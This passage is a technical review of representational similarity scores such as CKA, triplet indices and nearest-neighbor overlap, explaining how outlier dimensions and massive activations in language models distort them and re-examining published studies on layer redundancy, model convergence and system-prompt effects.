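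Ranking reduces the effect of extreme tokens much more when there are more inputs. One extreme token among 1,000 appears in 0.2% of the pairs. If the first token of every 128-token text is extreme, about 1.6% of pairs contain one first token and one later token, and two otherwise unrelated layers score about 0.05 under Spearman RSA.

Adding inputs doesn't reduce the distortion from a dimension with high variance on every token. The next table uses the 768-dimensional layers with outliers of variance 100, Euclidean distance and unlimited samples.

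| Comparison | Pearson, on squared distances | Spearman | Score without the outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outlier, everything else unrelated | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Identical, but one dimension enlarged tenfold in one layer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Identical, plus a private outlier in each layer | 0.07 | 0.20 | 1 |

Spearman correlation moves every score in the right direction, but not far enough to change how a reader would interpret it.

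### Triplet and quadruplet comparisons

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, proposed two scores that use nothing but comparisons between distances. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) picks an anchor input $i$ and two others, $j$ and $k$, and checks whether both representations agree on which of the two is closer to the anchor. The score is the fraction of triplets on which they agree:

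$$\mathrm{TSI}(X,Y) = P_{(i,j,k)}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(d_X(i,j)-d_X(i,k)\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(d_Y(i,j)-d_Y(i,k)\big)\Big]$$

The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) uses four different inputs and checks whether both representations agree on which of two separate pairs is closer together. Either score can use any distance, and the default is Euclidean.

If two representations are independent and ties are rare, each comparison agrees half the time, so both scores are 0.5 on average. This holds for any number of inputs, any width and any distribution. Soares and colleagues confirmed it on points drawn uniformly from a cube, where ordinary CKA again showed its small-sample bias. A score of 0.5 therefore means no relationship. Sampling about 18,400 random triplets is enough to estimate either score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the dataset.

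Outlying inputs have a limited effect, because each input takes part in only a small fraction of the comparisons. Suppose $U$ is the set of inputs that are not outliers, out of $N$ in total. The fraction of triplets drawn entirely from $U$ is

$$c_{\mathrm{TSI}} = \frac{|U|\,(|U|-1)\,(|U|-2)}{N(N-1)(N-2)},$$

and the TSI of all the inputs differs from the TSI of $U$ alone by at most $1 - c_{\mathrm{TSI}}$. The bound for QSI has one more factor of the same kind. If the first token of every 128-token text is extreme, those tokens can move TSI by at most about 0.023 and QSI by about 0.031, however large their activations are.

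Soares and colleagues tested the bound with a version of an experiment in which Davari and colleagues lowered CKA by moving a few points. They used two sets, 1,000 points from a 50-dimensional cube and a vision transformer's representations of 10,000 images. In each set they moved 2% of the points in random directions by increasing multiples of the average distance between points, then compared the altered set with the original. CKA dropped to nearly zero, while TSI stayed close to its lower bound, which is 94% when 980 of 1,000 points are unchanged.

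The experiment shows that the score is robust when some rows are altered, as happens when a few tokens have massive activations. But an outlier dimension that is large on most tokens alters every row, so $U$ is empty, $c_{\mathrm{TSI}}$ is 0, and the bound guarantees only that the score lies between 0 and 1. In the four-input example, the two layers agree on 4 of the 12 triplet comparisons without an outlier, on 8 with outlier A, and on all 12 with outlier B.

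A shared outlier dimension also raises TSI and QSI in wide layers. Soares and colleagues prove that a weighted average of the two scores equals a version of Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, computed over the two tables of distances and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With many inputs, nearly all the weight falls on QSI, which is then about $(\tau+1)/2$ and therefore close to a form of RSA. For two layers that share only the outlier of variance 100, $\tau$ is about 0.57, and QSI and TSI are both about 0.78. These scores mean that the layers agree on about 78% of distance comparisons, although without the outlier they would agree on 50%.

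### Shared nearest neighbors

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap compares only the closest inputs. For each input, it lists the $k$ nearest other inputs in each representation and counts how many appear on both lists:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\mathcal N_k^X(i)\cap\mathcal N_k^Y(i)\big|$$

Here $\mathcal N_k^X(i)$ is the set of neighbors of input $i$ in $X$. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that two independent representations score $k/(n-1)$ on average, regardless of their widths. With 1,000 inputs and $k=10$, this average is about 0.01.

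CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment) combines this score with CKA. It zeroes every entry of the two Gram matrices except those for pairs that are neighbors in both representations, then computes CKA from the remaining entries. As $k$ approaches the number of inputs, CKNNA becomes ordinary CKA.

Much of the code for both scores picks the inputs with the largest inner products as neighbors. Soares and colleagues kept this default, with $k=10$, to match the original implementations. *CHORD* (2026), a method that detects hallucinations by comparing language models, also finds neighbors by inner product. An input with a very long vector has a large inner product with every input whose vector points even slightly in the same direction, so it enters the neighbor lists of inputs that are far from it.

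In the outlier experiment, mKNN and CKNNA both fell to nearly zero. Soares and colleagues attribute the fall to this effect, a disruption that they say a single outlier can cause. The size of the disruption depends on $k$. One sufficiently extreme input has a positive inner product with about half of the others. When $k = 10$, it takes one of the ten places on each of their lists, which lowers mKNN by about 0.05. The experiment moved 20 of the 1,000 points. About ten of those 20 have a positive inner product with a typical input, enough to fill its whole list, so the expected overlap is only about 0.09.

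Under Euclidean distance, an extreme input is far from all the others, so it rarely enters another input's neighbor list. When Soares and colleagues switched to Euclidean neighbors, both scores stayed near 1 for the same outliers. Scaling every vector to length 1 before finding neighbors also removes the effect of length, and inner product, cosine and Euclidean distance then give the same neighbors.

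Choosing neighbors by Euclidean distance does not fully protect CKNNA from high-variance dimensions in language models. The first tokens of different texts are nearly identical, so they are one another's neighbors in both layers. Their very large inner products therefore stay in the Gram matrices and could account for nearly all of the score. mKNN counts each first token as one input, so with 128-token texts, first tokens account for at most 0.8% of the score.

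An outlier dimension with high variance on every token inflates mKNN much less than CKA, but it can easily lower mKNN. Assuming normally distributed activations, 1,000 inputs and $k=10$, two layers that share only the outlier of variance 100 have an overlap of roughly 0.03, barely above chance. The overlap is low because two inputs can be neighbors whenever their outlier values are within about half a standard deviation of each other. That leaves hundreds of candidates, and the other 767 dimensions determine which of these are nearest. But if the two layers are identical except that one dimension is ten times larger in one of them, the overlap drops from 1 to roughly 0.4.

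The overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 pairs of a vision model and a language model on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned images. With $k=10$, the median overlap fell from 0.091 on the smallest set to 0.0085 on the largest. In a larger set, an input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so a high overlap requires the models to agree on finer differences. The overlap was far more stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the number of images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that mKNN with a fixed $k$ decayed as the test set grew from 1 to 49 images per class, while RSA and linear CKA stayed stable. mKNN scores from test sets of different sizes are comparable only if $k/n$ is about the same, where $n$ is the number of inputs.

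### CKA with a radial basis function kernel

With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel that Kornblith and colleagues studied, $\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/\ell)$, every entry of the Gram matrix lies between 0 and 1. An extreme token has entries near 0 with all ordinary tokens, and they stay near 0 if the token moves ten times farther away. The bandwidth $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs can be before their entry falls close to 0.

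A common choice is to set $\ell$ from the median distance between inputs. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) does this, using the distances from both representations it compares. An outlier that occurs on only a few tokens hardly shifts the median.

First tokens can still distort RBF CKA, even though each kernel entry is bounded. In a layer of 768 uncorrelated dimensions of variance 1, with $\ell$ equal to the typical squared distance, two ordinary tokens have an entry of about 0.37, with little variation. Two first tokens have an entry near 1, and a first token has an entry near 0 with any other token. Suppose two layers share only this pattern, with one first token in every 128. With unlimited samples, their RBF CKA is about 0.39, whereas their linear CKA is close to 1. The RBF value does not depend on the size of the massive activations, provided they separate first tokens from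 other tokens by much more than the bandwidth.

The RBF kernel helps even less when a dimension has high variance on every token, because its exponent still contains the squared Euclidean distance. For the two layers that share only the outlier of variance 100, RBF CKA with a bandwidth equal to the average squared distance is about 0.90, compared with 0.93 for linear CKA.

A narrower bandwidth makes the score more local, but as $\ell$ shrinks, all the off-diagonal entries approach 0 and both matrices approach the identity matrix, so ordinary CKA approaches 1 for any two layers. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) used a narrow RBF kernel as a local measure when comparing 64 vision models. Its average scores for pairs of models correlated highly with those from linear CKA and Spearman RSA, so the choice of score made little difference. This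 may not hold for language models with massive activations, which the comparison did not include.

### Distorting all distances by one increasing function

CKA and neighbor overlap can also disagree when no dimension is an outlier. Shi, Han and colleagues looked at two representations whose distances are related by a single increasing function. Such a function could compress all large distances while keeping every pair in the same order. Because the order is preserved, each input has the same neighbors in both representations, and mKNN, Spearman RSA, TSI and QSI all equal 1. CKA also depends on the sizes of the distances, so it can fall below 1.

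Their example starts with vectors of length 1 and replaces every entry of the Gram matrix $K$ with $\exp(\beta(K_{ij}-1))$, which is an RBF kernel whose bandwidth shrinks as $\beta$ grows. All squared distances change from $D$ to $2-2e^{-\beta D/2}$, an increasing function of $D$. For small $\beta$, the CKA between the original and distorted matrices is close to 1. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches

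$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{eff}}}{n-1}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective dimension of the original representation. With 1,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 10, CKA falls to 0.10 while the order of the distances stays exactly the same.

Shi, Han and colleagues then checked whether real models differ in this way. For 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, they fitted increasingly flexible functions that predict one model's squared distances from the other's. After a straight-line fit, allowing any increasing function explained a median of only 0.04% to 0.12% more of the mismatch, depending on the layer. Most of the mismatch came from differences in which pairs of inputs were closer, so an increasing distortion can't account for the differences between the models' CKA and mKNN scores.

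An outlier dimension adds a different amount to each pair's distance and so changes the order of the distances. Spearman RSA, TSI and mKNN depend on that order, so outlier dimensions can still distort them.

Preprocessing had a much larger effect in the same study. Shi, Han and colleagues correlated the size of BLOOMZ language models with their similarity to vision models at a middle layer, after subtracting the score expected from random pairing. When they clipped extreme values and then scaled each vector to length 1, the correlation was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN, which measures neighbor overlap. When they only scaled the vectors, it was −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for mKNN. Clipping affects extreme values in any column and on any token, so the reversal doesn't establish that outlier dimensions were the cause. But it occurred with both scores, so switching to neighbor overlap did not remove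 the dependence on clipping.

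## Which conclusions about layer and model similarity are exposed

Researchers use CKA to argue that some transformer layers are redundant, that a model works in separate stages, that different models converge on similar representations, and that a prompt or fine-tuning barely changes a model's computation. Outlier dimensions could produce or hide each of these results, so the strength of each claim depends on how the study computed its CKA scores and what other evidence supports it.

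To reduce redundancy, *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) merged neighboring layers, while *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) grouped layers from anywhere in a model and kept one from each group. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) looked for boundaries between stages. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models, and *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured how much system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text) change a model's activations. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021) compared models before and after fine-tuning.

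| Study | Result | Rows of the activation matrix | Site | Estimator | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Zhu and colleagues | Middle layers of three Llama-type models form a block; the first two layers and the last stand apart | "Samples" | Layer output | Ordinary linear CKA | Centering only |
| Usama and Jung | 3.6 to 15.9 times as many distant as adjacent layer pairs have CKA of 0.8 or more | 512 texts, each an average of 128 tokens | Layer output | Ordinary linear CKA | Centering only |
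| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-4B has several compartments; Llama-3.1-8B is nearly uniform between its first and last layers | 32 averages of tokens from 200 prompts | Layer output | Ordinary linear CKA | Centering only |
| Usama and Chang, convergence | Mean CKA between models is 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones | Last input token of 201 or 224 problems | Layer output | Ordinary linear CKA | Centering only |
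| Usama and Chang, system prompts | CKA falls below 0.95 in 50.3% of layers for persona prompts and 7.3% for safety prompts | Tokens of one query, with scores averaged over 100 queries | Layer output | Ordinary linear CKA | Centering only |
| Phang and colleagues | After fine-tuning, later layers resemble one another but not the original model | Classifier token of each validation text | Layer output | CKA | None in the main text |

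The five studies from 2025 and 2026 all use ordinary CKA on the residual stream without standardizing it, so outlier dimensions keep their full weight. No study seems to have computed layer-by-layer CKA in a current language model before and after removing or standardizing its outlier dimensions. The claim that these dimensions could distort the five studies' results is therefore an inference from the arithmetic of CKA and from what other researchers have measured in the same models.

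### Redundant layers

Ding, Zhu and colleagues plotted CKA between all pairs of layers in LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They excluded the first two layers and the last from merging because these resembled the others less. They chose the merges themselves using cosine similarity rather than CKA. Their method starts near the top of the model and merges neighboring layers as long as the final hidden states keep a high enough cosine similarity to those of the original model.

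Massive activations may account for part of the block in the heatmaps. In LLaMA2-7B, they last from layer 2 to layer 30 of 32, which is nearly the whole block. They could produce the block on their own if the rows of the activation matrices are tokens and include the first token of each text. In the cosine test, a large constant coordinate in the final hidden states would keep the similarity near 1 even if merging had changed most of the other coordinates.

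The accuracy of the merged models doesn't depend on either score. LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 66.8% to 61.9% when merging removed 20% of its layers (7 of 32), and to 51.9% when it removed 35% (12 of 32). Shortened-LLM, which deletes layers by their estimated importance without comparing them, reached 58.4% and 52.3%. Merging similar layers was clearly better at 20% but not at 35%. On Vicuna-7B, merging was better at both, with 62.6% against 60.9% at 20% and 56.3% against 53.5% at 35%.

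Usama and Jung computed CKA between all layers of 13 models and counted the pairs that scored at least 0.8. In Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of those pairs were adjacent layers and 125 were not. They concluded that redundancy between distant layers is far more common than redundancy between neighbors. But a model with $L$ layers has $L-1$ adjacent pairs and $(L-1)(L-2)/2$ others, so non-adjacent pairs would outnumber adjacent ones by a factor of $(L-2)/2$ if every pair passed. As a share of the available pairs, adjacent layers in Qwen2.5-7B passed the threshold more often than non-adjacent ones.

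| Model | Ratio of distant to adjacent pairs | Adjacent pairs that pass | Distant pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9 | 35 of 35 (100%) | 555 of 595 (93%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.0 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 12.1 | 31 of 31 (100%) | 376 of 465 (81%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | 26 of 27 (96%) | 125 of 351 (36%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 114 of 595 (19%) |

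Adjacent layers are more likely to be similar, except in Gemma-2-2B, where every pair passes.

Averaging over texts of equal length and then centering largely protects these scores from massive activations on the first token. The counts for Qwen3-4B are consistent with this. Its massive activations last from layer 7 to about layer 33, and if they determined the scores, all 325 distant pairs within that range should pass, but only 114 pairs in the whole model do. An outlier dimension that varies from text to text could still distort the scores in either direction, because averaging does not remove it.

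The small number of texts could also inflate the scores. Gemma-2-2B is 2,304 wide, and two unrelated layers of that width with equal variance in every dimension would score 0.82 on 512 texts, enough to pass the cutoff. Real layers have a lower effective dimension, so the bias is probably smaller, but only debiased scores would show by how much.

To compress a model, Usama and Jung kept the layer in each group that changed its input the most, deleted the rest and briefly retrained what remained. Halving Qwen2.5-7B this way raised its perplexity from 6.67 to 26.65, while ShortGPT, which scores layers one at a time, raised it to 44.92. Grouping gave lower perplexity than ShortGPT on 12 of the 13 models, and the difference was statistically significant on 10. Grouping therefore provides useful information, but a fourfold rise in perplexity suggests that many of the deleted layers were not redundant.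 When both methods deleted only a third of the layers, ShortGPT did slightly better (12.28 against 12.45).

Most of these results provide little evidence about CKA, because Usama and Jung grouped the layers of nine models, including Qwen2.5-7B, by cosine similarity. They tested CKA on Qwen2.5-7B in a simpler version of their method that kept the most typical layer of each group. With one random seed, CKA grouping gave a perplexity of 48.9, compared with 35.0 for cosine grouping and 42.5 for ShortGPT. For the four models whose layers they did group by CKA, the full method significantly outperformed ShortGPT on three and tied with it on SmolLM3-3B.

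Skipping one layer at a time tests redundancy more directly. In Qwen2.5-7B, skipping one of layers 7–17 raised perplexity by about 4 on average, while skipping one of layers 0–2 or 25–27 raised it by 312. Yet the clustering had put the six early and late layers in a single group. Next-word predictions read directly from those six layers were between 2% and 78% accurate, so the layers are not interchangeable. Massive activations might explain the grouping. They appear at layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, and if they fade near the end, as in Qwen3-4B, the early and late layers may have been grouped mainly because both differ from the middle.

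### Why cosine similarity failed for four models

Usama and Jung group layers by cosine similarity, but switch to CKA if the grouping is degenerate, meaning that one group holds more than 40% of the layers or the group sizes have low entropy. The largest group held 58% of the layers in SmolLM3-3B, 54% in Qwen3-1.7B, 50% in Qwen3-4B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B. In the other nine models, it held at most 22%.

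Their explanation is that some models concentrate information at a few token positions, which cosine similarity overweights and CKA averages out. But they computed both scores from the same averages over tokens, so neither score could treat the positions differently. Their measurements don't support the explanation either. The 5% of positions with the most variance accounted for 68.4% of the variance in Mistral-7B, compared with 14.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 15.8% in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Cosine similarity did not collapse for Mistral-7B, though, and the measurements don't include any of the four models where it did.

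The difference between the scores more likely comes from centering, which CKA includes and cosine similarity does not. Suppose two layers share a first-token value of 1,000, which averaging turns into a constant 7.8. If the rest of each averaged vector has length 3 and is unrelated to the other layer's, their cosine similarity is $61/(61+9)$, or 0.87. All layers with the massive activation would look alike, and a clustering method could group them together.

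Massive activations occur in Qwen3-4B, and in Gemma-2-2B when a BOS token is present. But they also occur in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, where cosine similarity worked normally. Qwen3-8B is an especially close comparison because, like Qwen3-4B, it has 36 layers and its massive activations appear at layer 7. Their presence alone is therefore not enough to cause the collapse, although their size relative to the other coordinates may matter. Usama and Jung did not test outlier dimensions, so the cause remains unknown. Subtracting each dimension's mean before computing cosine similarity would show whether a constant coordinate is responsible.

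The published group sizes are also inconsistent. Halving SmolLM3-3B's 36 layers requires 18 groups, but if one group holds 21 layers, only 15 remain for the other 17. Either some groups were empty or the figures come from a different grouping.

### Borders between stages

Goel and colleagues wanted to choose layers for speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model guesses several tokens and a large model then checks them. Some draft models receive hidden states from a few layers of the large model. To find layers that complement one another, Goel and colleagues computed CKA between all layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then scored the border between layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ as

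$$\delta_\ell = \lVert M_{\ell+1,:} - M_{\ell,:}\rVert_2,$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$, and $M_{\ell,:}$ is row $\ell$ of the heatmap. The score is high when two neighboring layers have very different similarities to the rest of the model.

A massive activation can create a sharp border by itself. Suppose one appears at layer 7 of a 36-layer model and lasts through layer 33, and CKA is 1 within layers 0–6 and within layers 7–33, but 0 between the two ranges. Then 34 entries of the row change by 1 between layers 6 and 7, so $\delta_6$ is at least $\sqrt{34}$, or about 5.8. If each of the 36 entries changed by only 0.05, $\delta_6$ would be 0.3.

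Something like this may have happened in Qwen3-4B. Goel and colleagues use matrix entropy to divide the model into early (0–6), middle (7–28) and late (29–35) layers. Matrix entropy is low when a few directions hold most of the squared length of the activations. The middle range starts at layer 7, where Shi and colleagues found that massive activations begin in a model of the same family. Even at the entropy's peak of 0.47, at layer 28, a single direction must hold at least 82% of the squared length. Matrix entropy is computed without centering the activations, though, so some of that share may come from a constant offset that CKA would remove.

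The CKA heatmaps depend on how Goel and colleagues prepared the tokens. They kept the 30% of tokens where the model was least certain about the next token. They then divided these into blocks of 32 and averaged the activations at each position across blocks, which left a matrix of 32 rows. Massive activations on the first token of the sequence can affect the heatmap only if the filter keeps that token. It would then always contribute to the first row, which could dominate the score.

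Small-sample bias inflates similarity scores either way. With 32 rows, two unrelated layers score 0.24 if their effective dimension is 10 and 0.76 if it is 100. The bias raises low scores the most, which makes borders between groups of layers harder to see. It may be one reason most layers of Llama-3.1-8B looked alike.

The test on draft models gives little support for choosing layers by CKA borders. Goel and colleagues chose layers either by entropy alone or by entropy from a shortlist of layers at strong CKA borders. With equal numbers of layers, draft models that used the shortlist had fewer tokens accepted on average in 13 of 16 comparisons and the same number in the other three. The differences were small. For Qwen3-4B with three layers, for example, the averages in one setting were 4.24 with the shortlist and 4.29 without it. Both methods did better there than the usual rule of thumb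 (4.20), but worse than it on Llama-3.1-8B.

The borders may still be real, since even a real border might not help a draft model. The layer-skipping results for Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence that the first and last layers do different work from the middle ones, but they don't show abrupt borders between stages.

### Convergence between models

In the convergence study, Usama and Chang gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, commonsense and truthfulness, and computed CKA for each of the 91 pairs of models. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Usama and Chang interpret the higher similarity on problems that most models failed as shared processing of the input, not shared reasoning.

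Using only the last input token excludes massive activations on the first token. CKA at the embedding layer was 0.000, so the prompts probably all ended with the same token. In that case the token's embedding doesn't vary, and centering leaves a matrix of zeros. Usama and Chang attribute the score to the models' different vocabularies, but ordinary CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated embeddings, as long as they vary. A common last token also prevents differences in punctuation from creating an outlier dimension.

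Persistent outlier dimensions could still distort the scores. Similarity fell from 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could detect whether the model would answer correctly to 0.274 in the layers after that point, and unrelated outliers in different models could have contributed to this drop. Macocco and colleagues found that many outliers are specific to the last layers. However, Usama and Chang cite studies that joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. The joins worked in early and middle layers but failed in late ones, which supports a real difference between late layers.

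Small-sample bias probably affects the absolute scores more. Trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 on all 800 problems, compared with 0.83 to 0.90 on groups of about 200. If a pair of models had a true CKA of 0.37 and an effective dimension of 500, ordinary CKA would give 0.61 on 800 problems and 0.82 on 200. The two analyses may have used different layers, so this shows only that the bias could be large enough to explain the gap. The study also reports a CKA of 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved. Five problems are too few to show similarity, since two unrelated models with an effective dimension of 50 would score 0.91.

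The bias can't explain the whole difference between hard and easy problems, because going from 201 to 224 rows changes the bias by at most 0.03. The mix of datasets might explain some of it. Within single datasets, the difference was +0.110 for science, +0.084 for truthfulness, +0.007 for commonsense and −0.122 for mathematics. These average only +0.02, compared with +0.067 for all problems together. Neighbor overlap, which doesn't depend on squared variances, was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584), but that could reflect the same mix of datasets.

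Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Part of this gap could be bias, since untrained networks probably have fewer dominant directions and so a higher effective dimension. But neighbor overlap was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435, and its chance level is only 0.006. Shared inputs and the general transformer design can make models similar even without training, so high similarity between trained models doesn't show that they learned the same things.

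Usama and Chang also tested whether the shared information affects the models' answers. They trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then removed the directions the classifier relied on. This changed only 1.5% of the answers in tests using the five problems all models had solved, and 5.5% in tests using the 224 easy problems. These results don't depend on CKA and support the conclusion that the shared information plays little part in producing the answers.

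### Prompts and fine-tuning

In the system-prompt study, Usama and Chang ran 17 models on 100 queries, with and without each of 20 system prompts. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA between the two conditions was below 0.95. The share of changed layers depended heavily on the kind of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Average share of layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as "Shakespearean actor" | 50.3% |
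| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety instructions | 7.3% |
| Minimal instructions | 4.9% |

Only the safety and minimal prompts, then, barely changed the activations.

An outlier dimension can keep CKA high even when the other dimensions change a lot. In a layer with 768 dimensions of variance 1, CKA drops below 0.95 once a prompt replaces the values of 39 dimensions with unrelated values of the same variance. If one dimension has variance 100 and the prompt doesn't change it, CKA drops below 0.95 only once the prompt replaces the values of 539 of the other 767 dimensions.

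A formula in the study leads to the same conclusion. Usama and Chang show that, for a small change $E$ in the centered activations $X$,

$$1-\mathrm{CKA} \lesssim \frac{2\lVert E\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F}.$$

The outlier of variance 100 makes the denominator 3.7 times larger, so the same change in the other dimensions can lower CKA by much less.

Short queries also hide changes. Each matrix covers a single query, and with 30 tokens and an effective dimension of 30, small-sample bias would turn a true CKA of 0.90 into a measured 0.95. Usama and Chang checked their cutoff by comparing activations under identical prompts. This gave a CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the cutoff is about 16 standard deviations below that value, not the 300 reported in the study. That gap makes false alarms unlikely, but it doesn't show that the method can detect changes in ordinary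 dimensions.

Outliers may have influenced which models appeared to change the most. OLMo-2-7B, which has no massive activations, had the most changed layers, at 68.8%. All six Qwen2.5 models had 20.1% or less, and Li and Subramani found that a few components dominate the middle layers of Qwen2.5 models. The Llama and Gemma models, whose variance is less concentrated, had between 33% and 64%. Mistral-7B is an exception, because it has massive activations but half its layers changed. The two matrices in each comparison need matching rows, so they may cover only the query's tokens, which come after the system prompt. In that case, only outliers on those tokens could have affected the scores.

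The differences between models can't come entirely from outliers, because models with more changed layers also changed their responses more. Usama and Chang measured the change in responses by word overlap and found a rank correlation of 0.761 with the share of changed layers. They also replaced activations with those from the run without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, doing this at the layers that had changed the most altered the responses more than doing it at the layers that had changed the least. However, the test used only 10 coding queries and measured how much code the responses contained, so it is weak evidence about safety prompts.

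The contrast between persona and safety prompts is more reliable than the ranking of models, because the study ran both kinds of prompt on the same models, with the same outliers. The outliers could still have hidden moderate changes from the safety prompts. They could also have inflated the study's correlation of 0.997 between the layer-by-layer scores of restrictive safety prompts and those of prompts that remove all restrictions. If an outlier dominates some layers more than others, it gives every prompt a similar pattern of scores across layers.

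Phang and colleagues compared RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, models from 2019 and 2020, before and after fine-tuning on 12 language tasks. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the early layers stayed similar to those of the original model, but the later layers became largely dissimilar to every layer of the original.

Those later layers closely resembled one another and the later layers of a model fine-tuned from a different random seed. Each row of the activation matrix came from a text's first token, the classifier token, so centering would remove any large value shared by all texts. The similarity probably comes from the classes. Once a layer separates positive reviews from negative ones, for example, that difference may dominate the variance in every later layer. The high-variance direction would then carry the information the task needs.

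Phang and colleagues tested the similarity by removing layers. With its top four layers removed and no retraining, RoBERTa still labeled Yelp reviews with 95.5% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for the full model. For ELECTRA, CKA showed little similarity between the later layers, and removing just one or two of them quickly reduced accuracy. CKA therefore correctly predicted which models could lose their top layers, though three models are limited evidence.

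### A checking procedure

A researcher can check a CKA result for outlier effects in five steps, most of which reuse the activations already recorded.

1. Compute the squared-variance shares of the largest principal component and the largest single dimension in each layer. If an outlier is uncorrelated with the other dimensions and its share is at most 5% in both layers, it can change CKA by at most about 0.05.
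2. Delete the largest component or dimension from each layer and recompute CKA, then repeat with the top two and top three. Several outliers can carry nearly the same pattern, as in the middle layers of GPT-2, so deleting only one may have no effect.
3. Drop the first token of each text and any other rows with very large norms from both layers, then recompute the shares and the scores. If the large share disappears, massive activations caused it. If it remains, the dimension has a high variance on most tokens, and the researcher should also report CKA after standardizing.
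4. Repeat each calculation with the rows of one layer shuffled, keeping first tokens among first tokens if they are still in the data. For comparisons between different models, also compute the scores for untrained versions of those models. Debiased CKA should replace ordinary CKA throughout if there are few rows.
5. Report all the scores, along with the tokens, the site in the layer, the estimator and the scaling.

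The baseline still matters after removing an outlier, as in the example of the two 768-dimensional layers that share only an outlier of variance 100 and are compared on 1,000 tokens with ordinary CKA.

| Calculation | Original rows | Shuffled rows |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Without the outlier | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Removing the outlier dimension lowers the similarity score from 0.93 to 0.43, and shuffling also gives 0.43 once the outlier is gone. The remaining 767 dimensions therefore show no similarity beyond chance. A reader who saw only the 0.93 would conclude that the layers are nearly identical, and one who saw only the 0.43 would conclude that they are moderately similar.
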